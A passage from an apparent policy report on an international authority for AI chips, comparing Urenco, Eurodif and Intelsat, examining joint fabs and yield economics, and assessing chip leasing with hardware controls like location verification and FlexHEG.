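Urenco later used black-box arrangements to expand abroad without sharing its technology as openly as it had in its early years. In these arrangements, the host or part-owner of a plant receives its output but has no access to the technology inside.

The three governments signed an agreement with the United States in Washington in July 1992. It still covers Urenco's plant at Eunice, New Mexico, according to a later treaty text from the Laka Foundation, a Dutch documentation centre on nuclear energy. Such an agreement allows classified information into the country so that the plant can be licensed and operate, and it controls what information flows back to Urenco.

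France switched to centrifuges because Eurodif's process used too much electricity to compete with them. In 2003 Areva, the state-owned French company that ran Eurodif, arranged to buy half of Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), the Urenco subsidiary that develops and makes centrifuges. A treaty covering the deal among France, Britain, Germany and the Netherlands took effect in July 2006. ETC supplies centrifuges to both companies, and the staff of the French plant run them without access to the design. The European Commission insisted that Areva and Urenco remain competitors in selling enriched uranium.

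A centrifuge suits this arrangement because it can spin for years without anyone opening it. A fab is harder to seal because its engineers constantly adjust hundreds of manufacturing steps, so the people who run it have to know the process. A black-box fab would therefore need staff from the company that owns the technology, and the host government and other shareholders would have to stay out of the engineering. Individual machines are easier to protect, since ASML's own engineers already do much of the servicing.

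### Eurodif and the fuel Iran never received

France and its partners set up Eurodif in 1973. It enriched uranium at Tricastin in southern France by gaseous diffusion, which pumps uranium gas through porous barriers repeatedly. Among the partners, only France knew how to make the barriers. The others invested money and received the right to a matching share of the output.

Eurodif thus gave away much less than Urenco, but its partners had to trust France's judgement. When diffusion became uncompetitive, they could vote on whether to replace it, but had no access to a detailed assessment of the new technology's risks. The owners of a leading-edge fab would face a similar choice every few years. The partners also had to pay for their share of the output whether they needed it or not. Italy, whose share was nearly a quarter, built fewer reactors than it had planned and paid for fuel it could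 not use.

Iran had the same problem on a smaller scale, and its quarrel with France became the hardest test of the model. It joined Eurodif in the mid-1970s under Shah Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, an ally of the West, by taking over a share that Sweden had given up. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif*, a French-Iranian holding company called Sofidif held 25 per cent of Eurodif. Iran owned 40 per cent of Sofidif, which gave it an indirect stake of 10 per cent in Eurodif. Iran was also to own 20 per cent of Coredif, a consortium set up to plan a second plant, directly.

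Iran paid for much of this in advance. Under agreements of February 1975, it lent the French Atomic Energy Commission $1 billion, guaranteed by the French state, according to the court findings in *Iran (Islamic Republic of) and Others v Société Eurodif*. The loan entitled Iran to buy 10 per cent of the enriched uranium, and in 1977 it paid another $180 million towards future deliveries, as Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment* reports. At full capacity, a tenth of the output would have fuelled roughly nine large reactors, but Iran had none in operation.

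Iran's revolution came in 1979, the year the plant started up. The new government had no interest in nuclear power at first, so it cancelled the contract, stopped paying and asked for its loan back. France replied that Iran owed compensation for the enrichment it had ordered. By May 1987, when Iran's parliament approved arbitration, France had agreed to repay $330 million, according to MEES's *Financial and Banking News* (1987). The two governments settled at the end of 1991, and Iran received $1.6 billion in all. American consumer prices had risen to about two and a half times their 1975 level, so Iran got back less in real terms than it had lent.

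By then Iran wanted the fuel after all. France refused to deliver it, saying the contract had expired in 1990. Iran kept its shares, but under the 1991 settlement it had "no access to technology and no right to take enriched uranium", as the French Ministry of Foreign Affairs put it in 2007. It was entitled only to dividends, and by 2007 United Nations sanctions had frozen the funds of the Iranian agency that held the shares.

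Arms Control Today reports that Iran treats the refusal as proof that foreign suppliers are unreliable. This is only partly fair, because Iran had cancelled the contract itself. But its experience does show that a shareholding gives little assurance of supply when the plant operates under one country's law and that country's government no longer wants to deliver. Eurodif had no treaty body between France and its partners like Urenco's Joint Committee. The arrangement protected French technology, but it could not stop Iran from enriching uranium. Iran built its own plants, and its first centrifuges copied a design that Khan had taken from Urenco.

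### Votes by size

Urenco's equal votes suited three partners of similar importance. A chip authority would have members of very different sizes, and recent proposals for an international AI project have looked to Intelsat, the organisation that built the first worldwide system of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, explains how it divided power. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at essentially all economically useful work.)

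The United States and its allies founded Intelsat in 1964. Each member's votes depended on its expected use of the system, which gave the United States 60.1 per cent. That share could fall as other countries joined, but not below 50.5 per cent. The United States could therefore block any decision, but to pass the most important ones it needed 12.5 percentage points of votes from other members. For budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 points if the members had not agreed within 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia together had exactly 8.5 per cent, so the Europeans could delay a launch but could not prevent it indefinitely. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

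Intelsat took two years to negotiate, less time than the International Atomic Energy Agency. The United States kept the group small and left the Soviet Union out. It also accepted temporary terms, with a promise to renegotiate, and the new agreement in 1973 capped the American vote at 40 per cent. Members had free access to Intelsat's inventions and technical data, and in the 1970s and 1980s countries began to operate their own domestic and regional systems. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

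Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) drafts a version of this for AI. The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes and could decide most matters alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members (six of the suggested nine). Half of the project's data centres would be in the United States, and all founders would hold switches that could shut the data centres down in case the Americans tried to take them over.

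The draft leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join. A project that buys chips might work without Taiwan, but an authority that wanted to own TSMC's fabs could hardly leave out the government that controls them. Allocating votes by usage would also give the United States a majority at first, because American companies buy most AI chips. This might appeal to Washington, but China would object to it as the Soviet Union objected to the majority in the UNAEC.

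The table compares the three organisations. For Intelsat it uses the rules of 1964.

| | Urenco | Eurodif | Intelsat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who votes | Three governments, unanimously | Shareholders, but France runs the plant | Members by usage, with extra support for major decisions |
| Who sees the technology | The three members, but not black-box hosts | France | All members |
| Who gets the product | Customers in member countries, and others if all three agree | Partners in proportion to investment, with surplus for export | All members, who pay for what they use |
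| If a partner leaves | It keeps its plant but loses the shared research and manufacturing | It loses its right to fuel and may have to fight for its money | It can build or join another system |
| If a partner becomes an enemy | Untested | France refused to deliver any fuel and kept its technology | Untested |

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) group of 2005 thought Urenco's model suited partners that already had the technology, and Eurodif's suited groups in which most partners lacked it. It also considered Eurodif the likelier pattern for turning an existing national plant into a multinational one, since the conversion would not spread any new know-how. Governments have made little use of this advice. They set up reserves of reactor fuel, including one in Kazakhstan owned by the IAEA, and Russia opened a centre at Angarsk whose foreign shareholders get no enrichment technology.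 Neither France nor the United States put its existing enrichment plants under a new international owner.

### What partners in joint fabs receive

Chipmakers already own some fabs jointly, mostly on terms like Eurodif's. TSMC owns 70 per cent of the European Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (ESMC), which is building a fab in Dresden, and the chip companies Infineon and NXP and the engineering group Bosch own 10 per cent each. TSMC will run the plant. According to NXP's annual report for 2025 (*Form 10-K*), its stake entitles it to 10 per cent of the capacity. The fab should eventually make 480,000 wafers a year, so each minority owner could claim about 48,000.

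The German government is contributing €5 billion to the ESMC fab, about half the cost, and receives no shares. In exchange, the fab must accept orders from any customer, reserve some access for small companies and universities, and give priority to essential products in a crisis (European Commission, *Commission approves €5 billion German State aid measure to support ESMC*, 2024). Germany will also get part of any profits above what the company now expects. A government can thus gain considerable influence over who receives chips by helping to pay for a plant, without owning it or seeing its technology.

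However, none of the partners will receive leading-edge chips. The Reuters report *EU approves German state aid for $11 billion TSMC chip plant*, published by XM, called the plant's processes "slightly behind" those used for AI. That understates the gap, because the plant's most advanced processes, 16 and 12 nm, belong to a generation that TSMC first mass-produced in 2015. TSMC has shared ownership where the technology is old and its partners are also its customers.

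NXP has taken on more risk in Singapore, where it owns 40 per cent of a new fab and the Taiwanese company Vanguard owns the rest. NXP is entitled to 40 per cent of the capacity and has promised to use at least 80 to 90 per cent of that share. It values this commitment at about $14.1 billion over 37 years, or about $380 million a year. If demand falls, NXP will be committed to capacity it does not need, as Italy was at Eurodif.

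A few chipmakers have gone further and shared technology as Urenco does. Japan's Kioxia and the American company SanDisk develop flash memory together and divide the output of their joint fabs in Japan. Their partnership, which began when Kioxia was part of Toshiba, has lasted more than two decades even though they sell competing products. In 2017 Toshiba put its memory business up for sale. Western Digital, which then owned SanDisk, argued that Toshiba needed its consent and went to arbitration. The two companies settled that December.

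### Two drafts for a fab

An authority could run a leading-edge fab on the model of either URENCO or Eurodif. These terms keep the main features of each and are meant to fix the faults that Iran, Italy and Khan exposed.

| | Eurodif version | Urenco version |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Any government that invests and accepts inspection | Governments whose companies already make leading-edge chips |
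| Operator | One company, such as TSMC | A joint company with staff from all members |
| Votes | By investment, with a two-thirds majority for output and expansion | One each; unanimity to export technology, and a majority for inspections and penalties |
| Technology | Stays with the operator | Shared, but with research, equipment and production in different countries |
| Product | Finished accelerators in proportion to investment, with a right to sell back any surplus | Members' orders first, up to an agreed cap |
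| Departure | Refund by a fixed formula | The member keeps its fab but loses joint research and supplies |
| Hostile partner | Other members, without the host, vote on stopping deliveries | Other members vote on suspension, and secrecy rules remain in force |

The Eurodif version would be easier to start. If a government owned 10 per cent of a fab making 20,000 leading-edge wafers a month, its share would be 24,000 wafers a year, enough for about half a million two-die accelerators on the earlier assumptions about yield and packaging. But the agreement would have to promise finished accelerators, so it would also have to secure memory, packaging and a licence from Nvidia or another designer.

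The right to sell back surplus chips would prevent Italy's problem, though the authority would have to bear the loss if demand collapsed. The rule on hostile partners is harder to enforce, because the host could block shipments even if members voted that a country was still entitled to its chips. The IAEA group recommended back-up suppliers for such cases. A chip authority could keep a reserve of accelerators in another country, but it would have to renew the reserve often.

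The Urenco version would give members more security, because each would understand the process and have part of the industry on its territory. Getting it wrong would also be much more dangerous, because TSMC, Samsung and Intel would have to show one another the methods their businesses depend on, and engineers from each could leave and take that knowledge with them. Dividing the work among countries would limit the damage, since few people would know the whole process. The chip industry already divides lithography, memory and processors among different countries, whereas Urenco needed two decades and a reorganisation to divide its work this way.

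Both drafts assume a degree of trust that existed when the enrichment companies began. Urenco's three founders were members of NATO, and the Shah's Iran was on good terms with France. Neither company has had rival great powers among its owners. If China and the United States both joined a chip authority, the Urenco version would give Chinese engineers the knowledge that American export controls are meant to deny them. The Eurodif version would keep that knowledge from them, but it would leave China dependent on deliveries from a plant run by others, as Iran once was. China already has its own chip industry as an alternative.

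## Whether an internationally owned fab could stay at the leading edge

Shares in a joint fab would be worth little if other plants soon made much better chips. *The Baruch Plan* said that its international Authority "must itself be the world's leader" in atomic knowledge and development. A chip authority could start out as the leader by taking over TSMC. It would then have to repeat TSMC's success with every new generation of chips, which several rich and experienced companies have failed to do.

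### What keeps a fab advanced

TSMC brings a new manufacturing process into volume production every two or three years: 5 nm in 2020, 3 nm at the end of 2022 and 2 nm in the last quarter of 2025. *台积电法说会* (张) reports from the company's October 2026 results call that the next process, A14, will enter trial production in 2027 and volume production in 2028. Development takes years, so TSMC works on several processes at once.

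TSMC spent about $6.4 billion on research and development in 2024, roughly a tenth of what it is spending on plants and equipment in 2026. A new process also reduces profits at first. TSMC's gross margin fell by 1.3 percentage points in the third quarter of 2026, mainly because 2 nm production was still building up. The members of a chip authority would have to approve spending on this scale every few years, before anyone knew whether the next process would work.

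Much of what makes a fab's process succeed is tacit knowledge, which engineers pick up on the job and can't fully write down, so money alone is not enough. Intel has dealt with this through its Copy Exactly policy, which has a new fab reproduce even those details of the original that nobody has shown to matter. When TSMC's first fab in Arizona fell behind schedule in 2023, the company blamed a shortage of skilled workers and sent technicians from Taiwan. The 1946 planners wanted an international staff with a balance of nationalities. A chip authority that replaced TSMC's engineers to achieve that balance would lose some of the tacit knowledge it had paid for.

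Chipmakers also help develop the machines they will later buy. In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung bought a combined 23 per cent of ASML and promised €1.38 billion for its research, much of it on EUV. TSMC now expects to adopt ASML's next type of EUV machine, High-NA, in 2030. It is waiting until the technology is mature and cheap enough for volume production, and its chief executive, C. C. Wei, denies that adopting it later than competitors is a disadvantage.

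Demanding customers also help keep a foundry at the leading edge. Designers start on a chip years before production, using a process design kit, a package of data from the foundry about what its process can make. The foundry learns from their complaints what to fix. Wei said that more customers were taking part in the development of A14 than had for 2 nm at the same stage. An authority with a monopoly would have the same customers, but they could no longer threaten to take their orders elsewhere.

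### How yields improve

A new process starts with many defects. To remove them, engineers run wafers, test the dies, look for patterns in the failures and trace each pattern to a machine or a step in the process. Then they make a change and run more wafers. A wafer spends roughly three months in a leading-edge fab, so engineers run many of these experiments in parallel.

How much each defect matters depends on the size of the chip. The yield formula that showed why Huawei benefits from smaller dies, with area *A* now in square centimetres and *D* in defects per square centimetre, is

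*Y* = e^(−*AD*)

The table applies it to a phone processor of 1 square centimetre and an AI processor of 8.14 square centimetres, the size of Nvidia's H100. A wafer holds about 63 of the AI processors.

| Defects per square centimetre | Phone processor yield | AI processor yield | Good AI processors per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 67% | 42 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 44% | 28 |
| 0.2 | 82% | 20% | 12 |
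| 0.4 | 67% | 4% | 2 |

From the same number of wafers, a plant with 0.2 defects per square centimetre makes less than half as many working AI processors as a plant with 0.1. For phone processors, the loss is under a tenth. A fab that is slightly behind can therefore be good at making phone chips but still do poorly with AI chips.

Real yields are higher than the formula predicts, because defects tend to cluster and because designers build in spares. Nvidia sells the H100 with 132 of its 144 main processing blocks switched on, so it can still sell a die with a few bad ones. Spares reduce the yield gap between two plants but don't eliminate it.

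Samsung's recent progress gives an idea of how long it takes to halve the number of defects. Its 2 nm yield was about 30 per cent in the middle of 2025, in the fifties in January 2026 and close to 60 per cent that September, according to industry sources cited by 鲍 in *三星电子2纳米良率接近60%，剑指台积电力争科技巨头订单*. If all the figures refer to the same chip, the formula implies that defect density fell by nearly 60 per cent, whatever the chip's size, which means it halved in about a year. At this rate, the plant with 0.2 defects is only about a year behind the plant with 0.1.

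High output speeds up learning because rare faults show up more often. Suppose a fault ruins one die in a thousand. A fab that processes 10,000 wafers of H100-sized dies a month produces about 630 cases, while a pilot line running 500 produces about 30, mixed in with many other failures. A chip authority that cut AI production sharply would slow its own learning unless it kept the same lines busy with phone chips.

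### Companies that fell behind

GlobalFoundries, an American chipmaker, stopped developing its 7 nm process in August 2018, saying that too few customers needed 7 nm chips to make them profitable. In September 2016 it had promised a process with more than twice the logic density of its existing one and 30 per cent better performance, according to Shen (2016) in *Globalfoundries unveils plan for 7nm FinFET manufacturing*. A year later its executives expected at least limited production by the end of 2018, and the company was installing its first EUV machine. IEEE Spectrum's *GlobalFoundries Halts 7-Nanometer Chip Development* noted that the decision to stop left only Intel, Samsung and TSMC at the leading edge. AMD, GlobalFoundries' most important customer, moved its future processors to TSMC, according to McLellan (2018) in *And Then There Were Three*.

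This case should worry the founders of a chip authority, because GlobalFoundries belonged to an investment fund of the Abu Dhabi government and so had a rich state behind it and no stock-market investors demanding quick profits. Its difficulty was sharing a small market with stronger rivals. An authority that owned all the leading fabs would avoid that difficulty, but one that built a single new fab and left TSMC in private hands would be in much the same position as GlobalFoundries.

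Intel's trouble had little to do with a lack of customers or money. It had led the industry for decades, its factories mainly made its own processors, and in 2020 it spent about $13.6 billion on research, including chip design, compared with TSMC's $3.7 billion. It planned to introduce its 10 nm process in about 2016 but did not reach volume production until 2019, after trying to fit 2.7 times as many transistors into the same area without EUV. In July 2020 it announced that its 7 nm process was also about a year late, because of a defect that lowered the yield.

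By late 2026 Intel had partly recovered. Its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said in November that the yield of its 18A process, which competes with TSMC's 2 nm, was "now at 70%", and that Intel had signed the first outside customer for the process. Tan did not say which measure of yield he meant (Rojas 2026, *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process*). If he meant the yield for chips of about one square centimetre, the simple formula gives only 5 per cent for a die the size of the H100. Intel's foundry business also lost $1.9 billion in the third quarter, even after cutting 18A costs by 40 per cent (Hsiao 2026, *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss*). The next process, 14A, looks more promising. *Intel 14A defect density is dropping faster than the company expected*, from Tom's Hardware, reports Intel's finance chief as saying that the process's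 defect density is falling at the best rate since 22 nm.

Samsung shows that being first is not enough either. It began making 3 nm chips in June 2022, six months before TSMC, but low yields kept most large customers away. Its first 2 nm phone processor used more power than Qualcomm's latest in some tests, and Samsung is now preparing an improved version of the process. Shortages at TSMC may give it another chance. Amazon and Google are reportedly considering Samsung as a manufacturer (Lee, 2026, *TSMC’s 2nm Bottleneck Opens Door for Samsung, but Yield Is Key*).

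Rapidus is the closest precedent for an authority building a fab from nothing. Toyota, Sony, SoftBank and five other Japanese companies founded it in 2022, and the Japanese government has provided $15 billion. It uses 2 nm technology from IBM, which made its first 2 nm test chip in 2021. Rapidus started its pilot line in April 2025 and soon had working transistors. But it has reportedly struggled to combine them into working memory cells, which every processor needs in large numbers (Shilov, 2026, *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node*).

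On 11 November 2026, EconoTimes' *Rapidus Says It Is Still Targeting Fiscal 2027 Mass Production* reported that the company still aimed to start mass production in the second half of the fiscal year that ends in March 2028. Three weeks later, Rapidus postponed some of its advanced chips to the fiscal year that ends in March 2029, or later. 环球网's *研发卡壳，日本“芯片国家队”推迟出货* (2026) explains that Rapidus had hoped to release two design kits at about the same time, one for uses such as cars and robots and one for AI data centres. AI customers kept asking for more, so the second kit needs major changes. TSMC usually starts a new process with easier products and moves on to harder ones, and Rapidus will now do the same. An authority that built a new fab to get AI chips would probably have to wait until the fab had made easier products first.

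### Joint research and joint production

Chipmakers have often shared research successfully. In 1987 fourteen American companies set up a research consortium, SEMATECH, to compete with Japan, and the US government paid about half of its annual budget of roughly $200 million. SEMATECH first planned to develop complete manufacturing processes in its own fab in Texas. Its members did not want to show rivals their best methods, so the consortium turned to improving the machines and materials they all bought. American chipmakers regained the largest share of the world market in the early 1990s. How much SEMATECH contributed to this is disputed, but its members thought it useful enough to pay for it themselves when federal funding ended in 1996. The economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow later found that members had reduced their own research spending, probably because the consortium saved them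 from duplicating one another's work.

The Belgian research centre imec was founded in 1984 with money from the Flemish government. Competing chipmakers send engineers to its cleanrooms in Leuven and pay for a share of the results, and toolmakers try out equipment there. In 2024 imec and ASML opened a laboratory in the Netherlands where chipmakers could experiment with a High-NA lithography machine before installing their own. Imec works on technology that is several years from the market, and each company then turns the results into a production process in its own fabs.

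Joint production of the most advanced processors has no comparable record. Even in memory, which is easier to produce jointly because every customer buys nearly the same chip, an ambitious attempt failed. In 1989 seven American companies, including IBM and Intel, planned to mass-produce DRAM through a joint company called US Memories. Memory prices then fell, the companies expected to invest and buy the chips held back, and the project collapsed in January 1990. Kioxia and SanDisk's flash memory partnership has lasted, but it has only two members and started with a single established producer.

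Research partners can use the same results without agreeing on much else, but the owners of a fab have to agree on whose chips to make first and when to close an old line. Their engineers also have to show one another exactly how they raise yields, which SEMATECH's members refused to do even though they all came from one country and feared the same competitor.

A chip authority would therefore have its best chance if it kept a successful company together and left one operator in charge. It might have little choice about this. 郑 (2026) reports in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* that when Tesla and SpaceX discussed cooperation on their planned Terafab, Wei said several forms of partnership were possible but TSMC must operate the plant. This favours an arrangement like Eurodif's over one like Urenco's, but the authority would then depend for its technical lead on engineers from one company and mostly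 one country.

### Whether the authority would need to lead

A lawful monopolist might not have to race. Companies introduce new processes quickly because a customer can switch to a competitor, as AMD did. If the authority owned every leading fab, its customers could not switch, and it could wait to adopt new machines until they were cheap and reliable.

It could also absorb the cost of poor yields. TSMC charges about $30,000 for a 2 nm wafer. At that price, a good H100-sized die would cost about $1,100 with 0.1 defects per square centimetre and $2,400 with 0.2. An accelerator with two dies would cost about $2,700 more to make at the higher defect rate. Buyers already pay tens of thousands of dollars for an accelerator and would probably accept the increase. The greater loss from falling behind would be in output, but an authority that meant to limit the number of AI chips might not mind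 that.

Delaying new processes is a weak way to slow AI, though some supporters of a chip authority would want it to be slow so that there was more time to make AI safe. TSMC says that 2 nm chips use 25 to 30 per cent less power than 3 nm chips at the same speed. Performance per accelerator has been growing by about 60 per cent a year, or roughly fourfold over the three years between those processes, so most of the improvement must come from better designs and larger packages. Designers could keep improving chips on an old process for some time. A cap on the number of chips would slow AI more directly, and the authority could impose one whether or not its technology was the best in the world.

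The main danger in going slowly is that a non-member could overtake the authority. If the authority stopped at 3 nm, where TSMC has a twofold lead over SMIC in transistor density, and SMIC gained 20 per cent every two or three years without EUV, SMIC would need about four such gains, or eight to twelve years, to catch up. A working Chinese EUV machine could shorten this considerably. A secret producer is less likely to take the lead, since leading-edge fabs are hard to hide, but it could still add chips made on an older process to a rival's supply.

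The authority might also be unable to speed up again when it saw a rival approaching. GlobalFoundries has not returned to the leading edge since it stopped pursuing it in 2018. Engineers who develop new processes would leave an organisation that had stopped developing them, and ASML and its suppliers would have less reason to develop better machines if their largest customer had stopped buying them.

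Baruch's Authority, unlike a company, was meant to lead in technology in order to "comprehend, and therefore to detect, misuse of atomic energy". Baruch thought only the best-informed agency could decide which activities were dangerous. Atomic control had what *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* calls "firm anchor points", chiefly the need for uranium, but chipmaking has none. A country could get round an authority by stacking dies, using memory in a new way or exposing a wafer several times on old machines, so the authority would need staff who understood how well each method worked.

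An organisation can sometimes understand a method without being the best at it. TechInsights, which has no fab, worked out the quality of Huawei's newest process by examining a phone processor, but only once the phone was on sale. An authority would want to know earlier. Even if it ran the leading plants, it could still overlook an important method. The Manhattan Project dropped the gas centrifuge in favour of other ways to enrich uranium, and captured German and Austrian scientists in the Soviet Union then made it practical. American researchers learned of the improved design from one of them, Gernot Zippe, in the late 1950s. An Authority that had put all its effort into running the best diffusion plants could have missed the centrifuge in the same way.

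Broad research therefore matters more for detecting misuse than leading in production does. A chip authority could run a research centre like imec that worked on every plausible route to better AI chips, including ones it did not plan to use, while its fabs introduced new processes at whatever pace the members chose. Monopolies have worked this way before. The American telephone monopoly AT&T invented the transistor at Bell Laboratories in 1947 but did not open its first large electronic exchange until 1965. The research would be cheap by the industry's standards, since imec's income is about €1 billion a year.

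A research centre would miss some of what a production fab learns, because it would process too few wafers to find the rare faults that hold down yields. It could show that a method was possible but would not know how many good chips a rival was getting from it. If the centre developed a better process and the authority decided not to use it, a non-member with the necessary machines could also steal the recipe and be the first to put it into production.

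## Leasing chips with built-in controls

A chip authority would have to decide the terms on which it supplies accelerators. A buyer could move them, resell them or use them in ways the authority had not approved. The planners of 1946 faced the same problem with reactor fuel and proposed leasing it in a form that was hard to turn into bombs.

### Denatured fuel

Denaturing works because ordinary chemistry cannot separate isotopes of the same element. Uranium-235 diluted with enough uranium-238 can still run a reactor but cannot make a practical bomb. The obvious isotope for diluting plutonium was plutonium-240, which forms in any reactor that makes plutonium. Its atoms sometimes split by themselves and release neutrons, which can start the chain reaction too early and weaken the explosion.

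*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* claimed that denatured fuel would lose nothing essential for peaceful purposes and that no known method could make an effective bomb from it. To make one, a government would have to either remove the denaturant, in plants smaller than Oak Ridge but still demanding, or find a new method, which would take "a very major scientific and technical effort".

The public thought denaturing was a stronger safeguard than the consultants had claimed. General Groves therefore called together twelve Manhattan Project scientists, and the State Department released their statement on 9 April 1946, twelve days after the report. Two of them, Oppenheimer and Thomas, had also helped to write the report. In the statement, reproduced with *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the scientists denied that denaturing alone could ever provide adequate safety. They estimated that a country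 would need one to three years to build separation plants and process enough material for a significant number of bombs, or only some months if it already had the plants. They therefore thought it unwise to count on even a year's warning without reasonable assurance that no such plants existed. They also conceded that some denatured material could still make a bomb, though a much less effective one.

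Baruch also thought the public had overestimated denaturing, but *The Baruch Plan* still has the Authority lease out denatured material, with further safeguards on its use.

The idea still works for uranium. Ordinary reactor fuel is in effect denatured, and the IAEA treats uranium with less than 20 per cent uranium-235 as unsuitable for direct use in a bomb. The idea has largely failed for plutonium. In 1962 the United States successfully tested a bomb made from what it called reactor-grade plutonium, though it has never published the exact mix of isotopes. The Department of Energy said in 1997 that virtually any combination of plutonium isotopes could be used to make a weapon. The main exception is plutonium that consists mostly of plutonium-238, which gives off too much heat.

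If the Authority had opened in the late 1940s, it would thus have leased out plutonium fuel as safe and later learned that it was not. Because it still owned the fuel, it would have had a legal right to take it back.

### What a chip lease would add

A lease could forbid customers to resell or sublet the chips and require them to admit inspectors. At the end of a fixed term, the authority would collect the chips, which would keep old ones off the second-hand market. Customers would also have to return broken chips, so that nobody could report a working chip as scrap and keep it.

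The United States once ran its civilian nuclear industry this way. Until Congress allowed private ownership in 1964, the federal government owned all the enriched uranium in the country and leased it to power companies.

Leasing ties up more money than selling. An accelerator that costs $40,000, leased for four years at 5 per cent interest, has to earn about $11,300 a year. If the authority bought $127 billion of accelerators every year, roughly what TSMC now earns from high-performance chips, it would soon have up to $325 billion tied up in leased hardware. If it resold the chips instead, it would get its money back within months.

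Legal title also depends on the courts of the country where the chips are. Chinese courts sided with Wingtech against Nexperia's Dutch managers, and an authority could not expect better treatment in a country that had decided to keep the leased chips. Hardware controls are meant to let the owner enforce the lease without going to court or collecting the chips.

### Four controls

| Control | What it would do | Maturity in late 2026 |
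|---|---|---|
| Location check | Show roughly where a chip is | In commercial use on a small share of chips |
| Expiring licence | Stop or slow a chip unless the authority renews its permission | Familiar in other products, but unproven on accelerators that a state wants to keep |
| Limit on linking | Restrict how fast a chip exchanges data, or with which others | Nvidia has sold chips with reduced speeds; approved groups of chips are still a design |
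| Report of use | Record how much a chip has worked, and perhaps on what | Basic measurements are routine; proof of what a chip computed is still research |

A location check can use the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key so that the server knows which chip has answered. If the reply takes *t* seconds, the chip can be no farther away than

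*d* = *ct* / 2

where *c* is about 300,000 kilometres a second. A chip in Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, could not answer a server in Singapore in less than about 17 milliseconds. A slow reply proves little, because networks add delays of their own, so the authority would need servers fairly close to its customers.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool, introduced in 2025, estimates a chip's location from these delays and from data about the server, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use it. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, equal to about 0.5% of all AI chips shipped by the end of 2025. Nvidia has confirmed that the tool could indicate which country a chip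 is in but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports*, 2026).

An expiring licence would give a chip a fixed allowance of hours or calculations. When the allowance ran out, the chip would need a new code from the authority. Intel has used the same basic technique to sell server processors with extra features that customers unlock by buying a licence. In 2024, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the research organisation RAND proposed a version for AI chips that would work without an internet connection. Of the four controls, this one would give the authority the most power and customers the most reason for fear, because the authority could shut down a country's data centres by refusing to renew their licences.

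Limits on linking chips come closest to denaturing, since they are meant to make a chip less useful for the dangerous purpose while leaving it useful for others. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of accelerators that exchange data constantly, whereas a much smaller group can run a finished one. American export rules of 2022 relied partly on this difference, and Nvidia responded by making versions of its A100 and H100 with slower links for China. The slower links made training harder but did not prevent it. China's DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of the slower H100s by arranging the work so that the chips communicated less. Kulp's group suggested a stricter rule under which each chip would exchange data quickly only with a fixed set of partners. The set would have to be fairly large, because the biggest models now need dozens of linked chips just to run.

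Basic reports of chip use are simple to produce because data-centre operators already record how busy their chips are and how much power they draw. These records are enough to spot a large undeclared training run. It is much harder to prove what a chip was computing without revealing a company's data or the design of its model.

### A programmable version

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would combine these controls in one device. James Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple set out the design in a series of papers in 2025. A second processor beside the accelerator would check each job against a set of rules and block any that broke them. A secure enclosure around both would detect tampering and could disable the accelerator.

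The rules would be updatable, because nobody knows what a dangerous training run will look like in five years. An update could require signatures from several governments, so that no single government could tighten or loosen the rules or switch off another's chips. The device would check compliance itself, so it would not have to send reports of a customer's work to anyone.

This suits an international owner better than a control that Nvidia or the US government could change alone. But members would have to verify that the chips they received matched the published design, and the enclosure would have to withstand attacks by government laboratories with plenty of time and many samples. FlexHEG was a proposal in 2025, and no maker of leading accelerators is known to sell anything like the full design.

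### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in May 2025 to stop chip smuggling to China, is the closest thing to a legal requirement for hardware controls. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*).

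The term could cover a signal from the chip, but it might also cover a company's own attestation or an occasional inspection, so the Act could become law without putting any new control into a chip. Rehman objects that inspections need only be "periodic", which would give a cheat time to move the evidence.

By early December 2026 the Act was close to passing. In November, lawmakers were considering adding it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the chip measures on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval was needed and reports that the final text could appear within days.

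Nvidia long opposed controls of this kind. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that building kill switches and back doors into chips would give hackers and hostile governments a permanent weakness to exploit. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the Act, says Nvidia representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this.

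Reber's objection is stronger against kill switches than against location checks, which don't require the ability to turn chips off. It also applies especially to a chip authority, because anyone who obtained its licensing keys could threaten all its customers at once.

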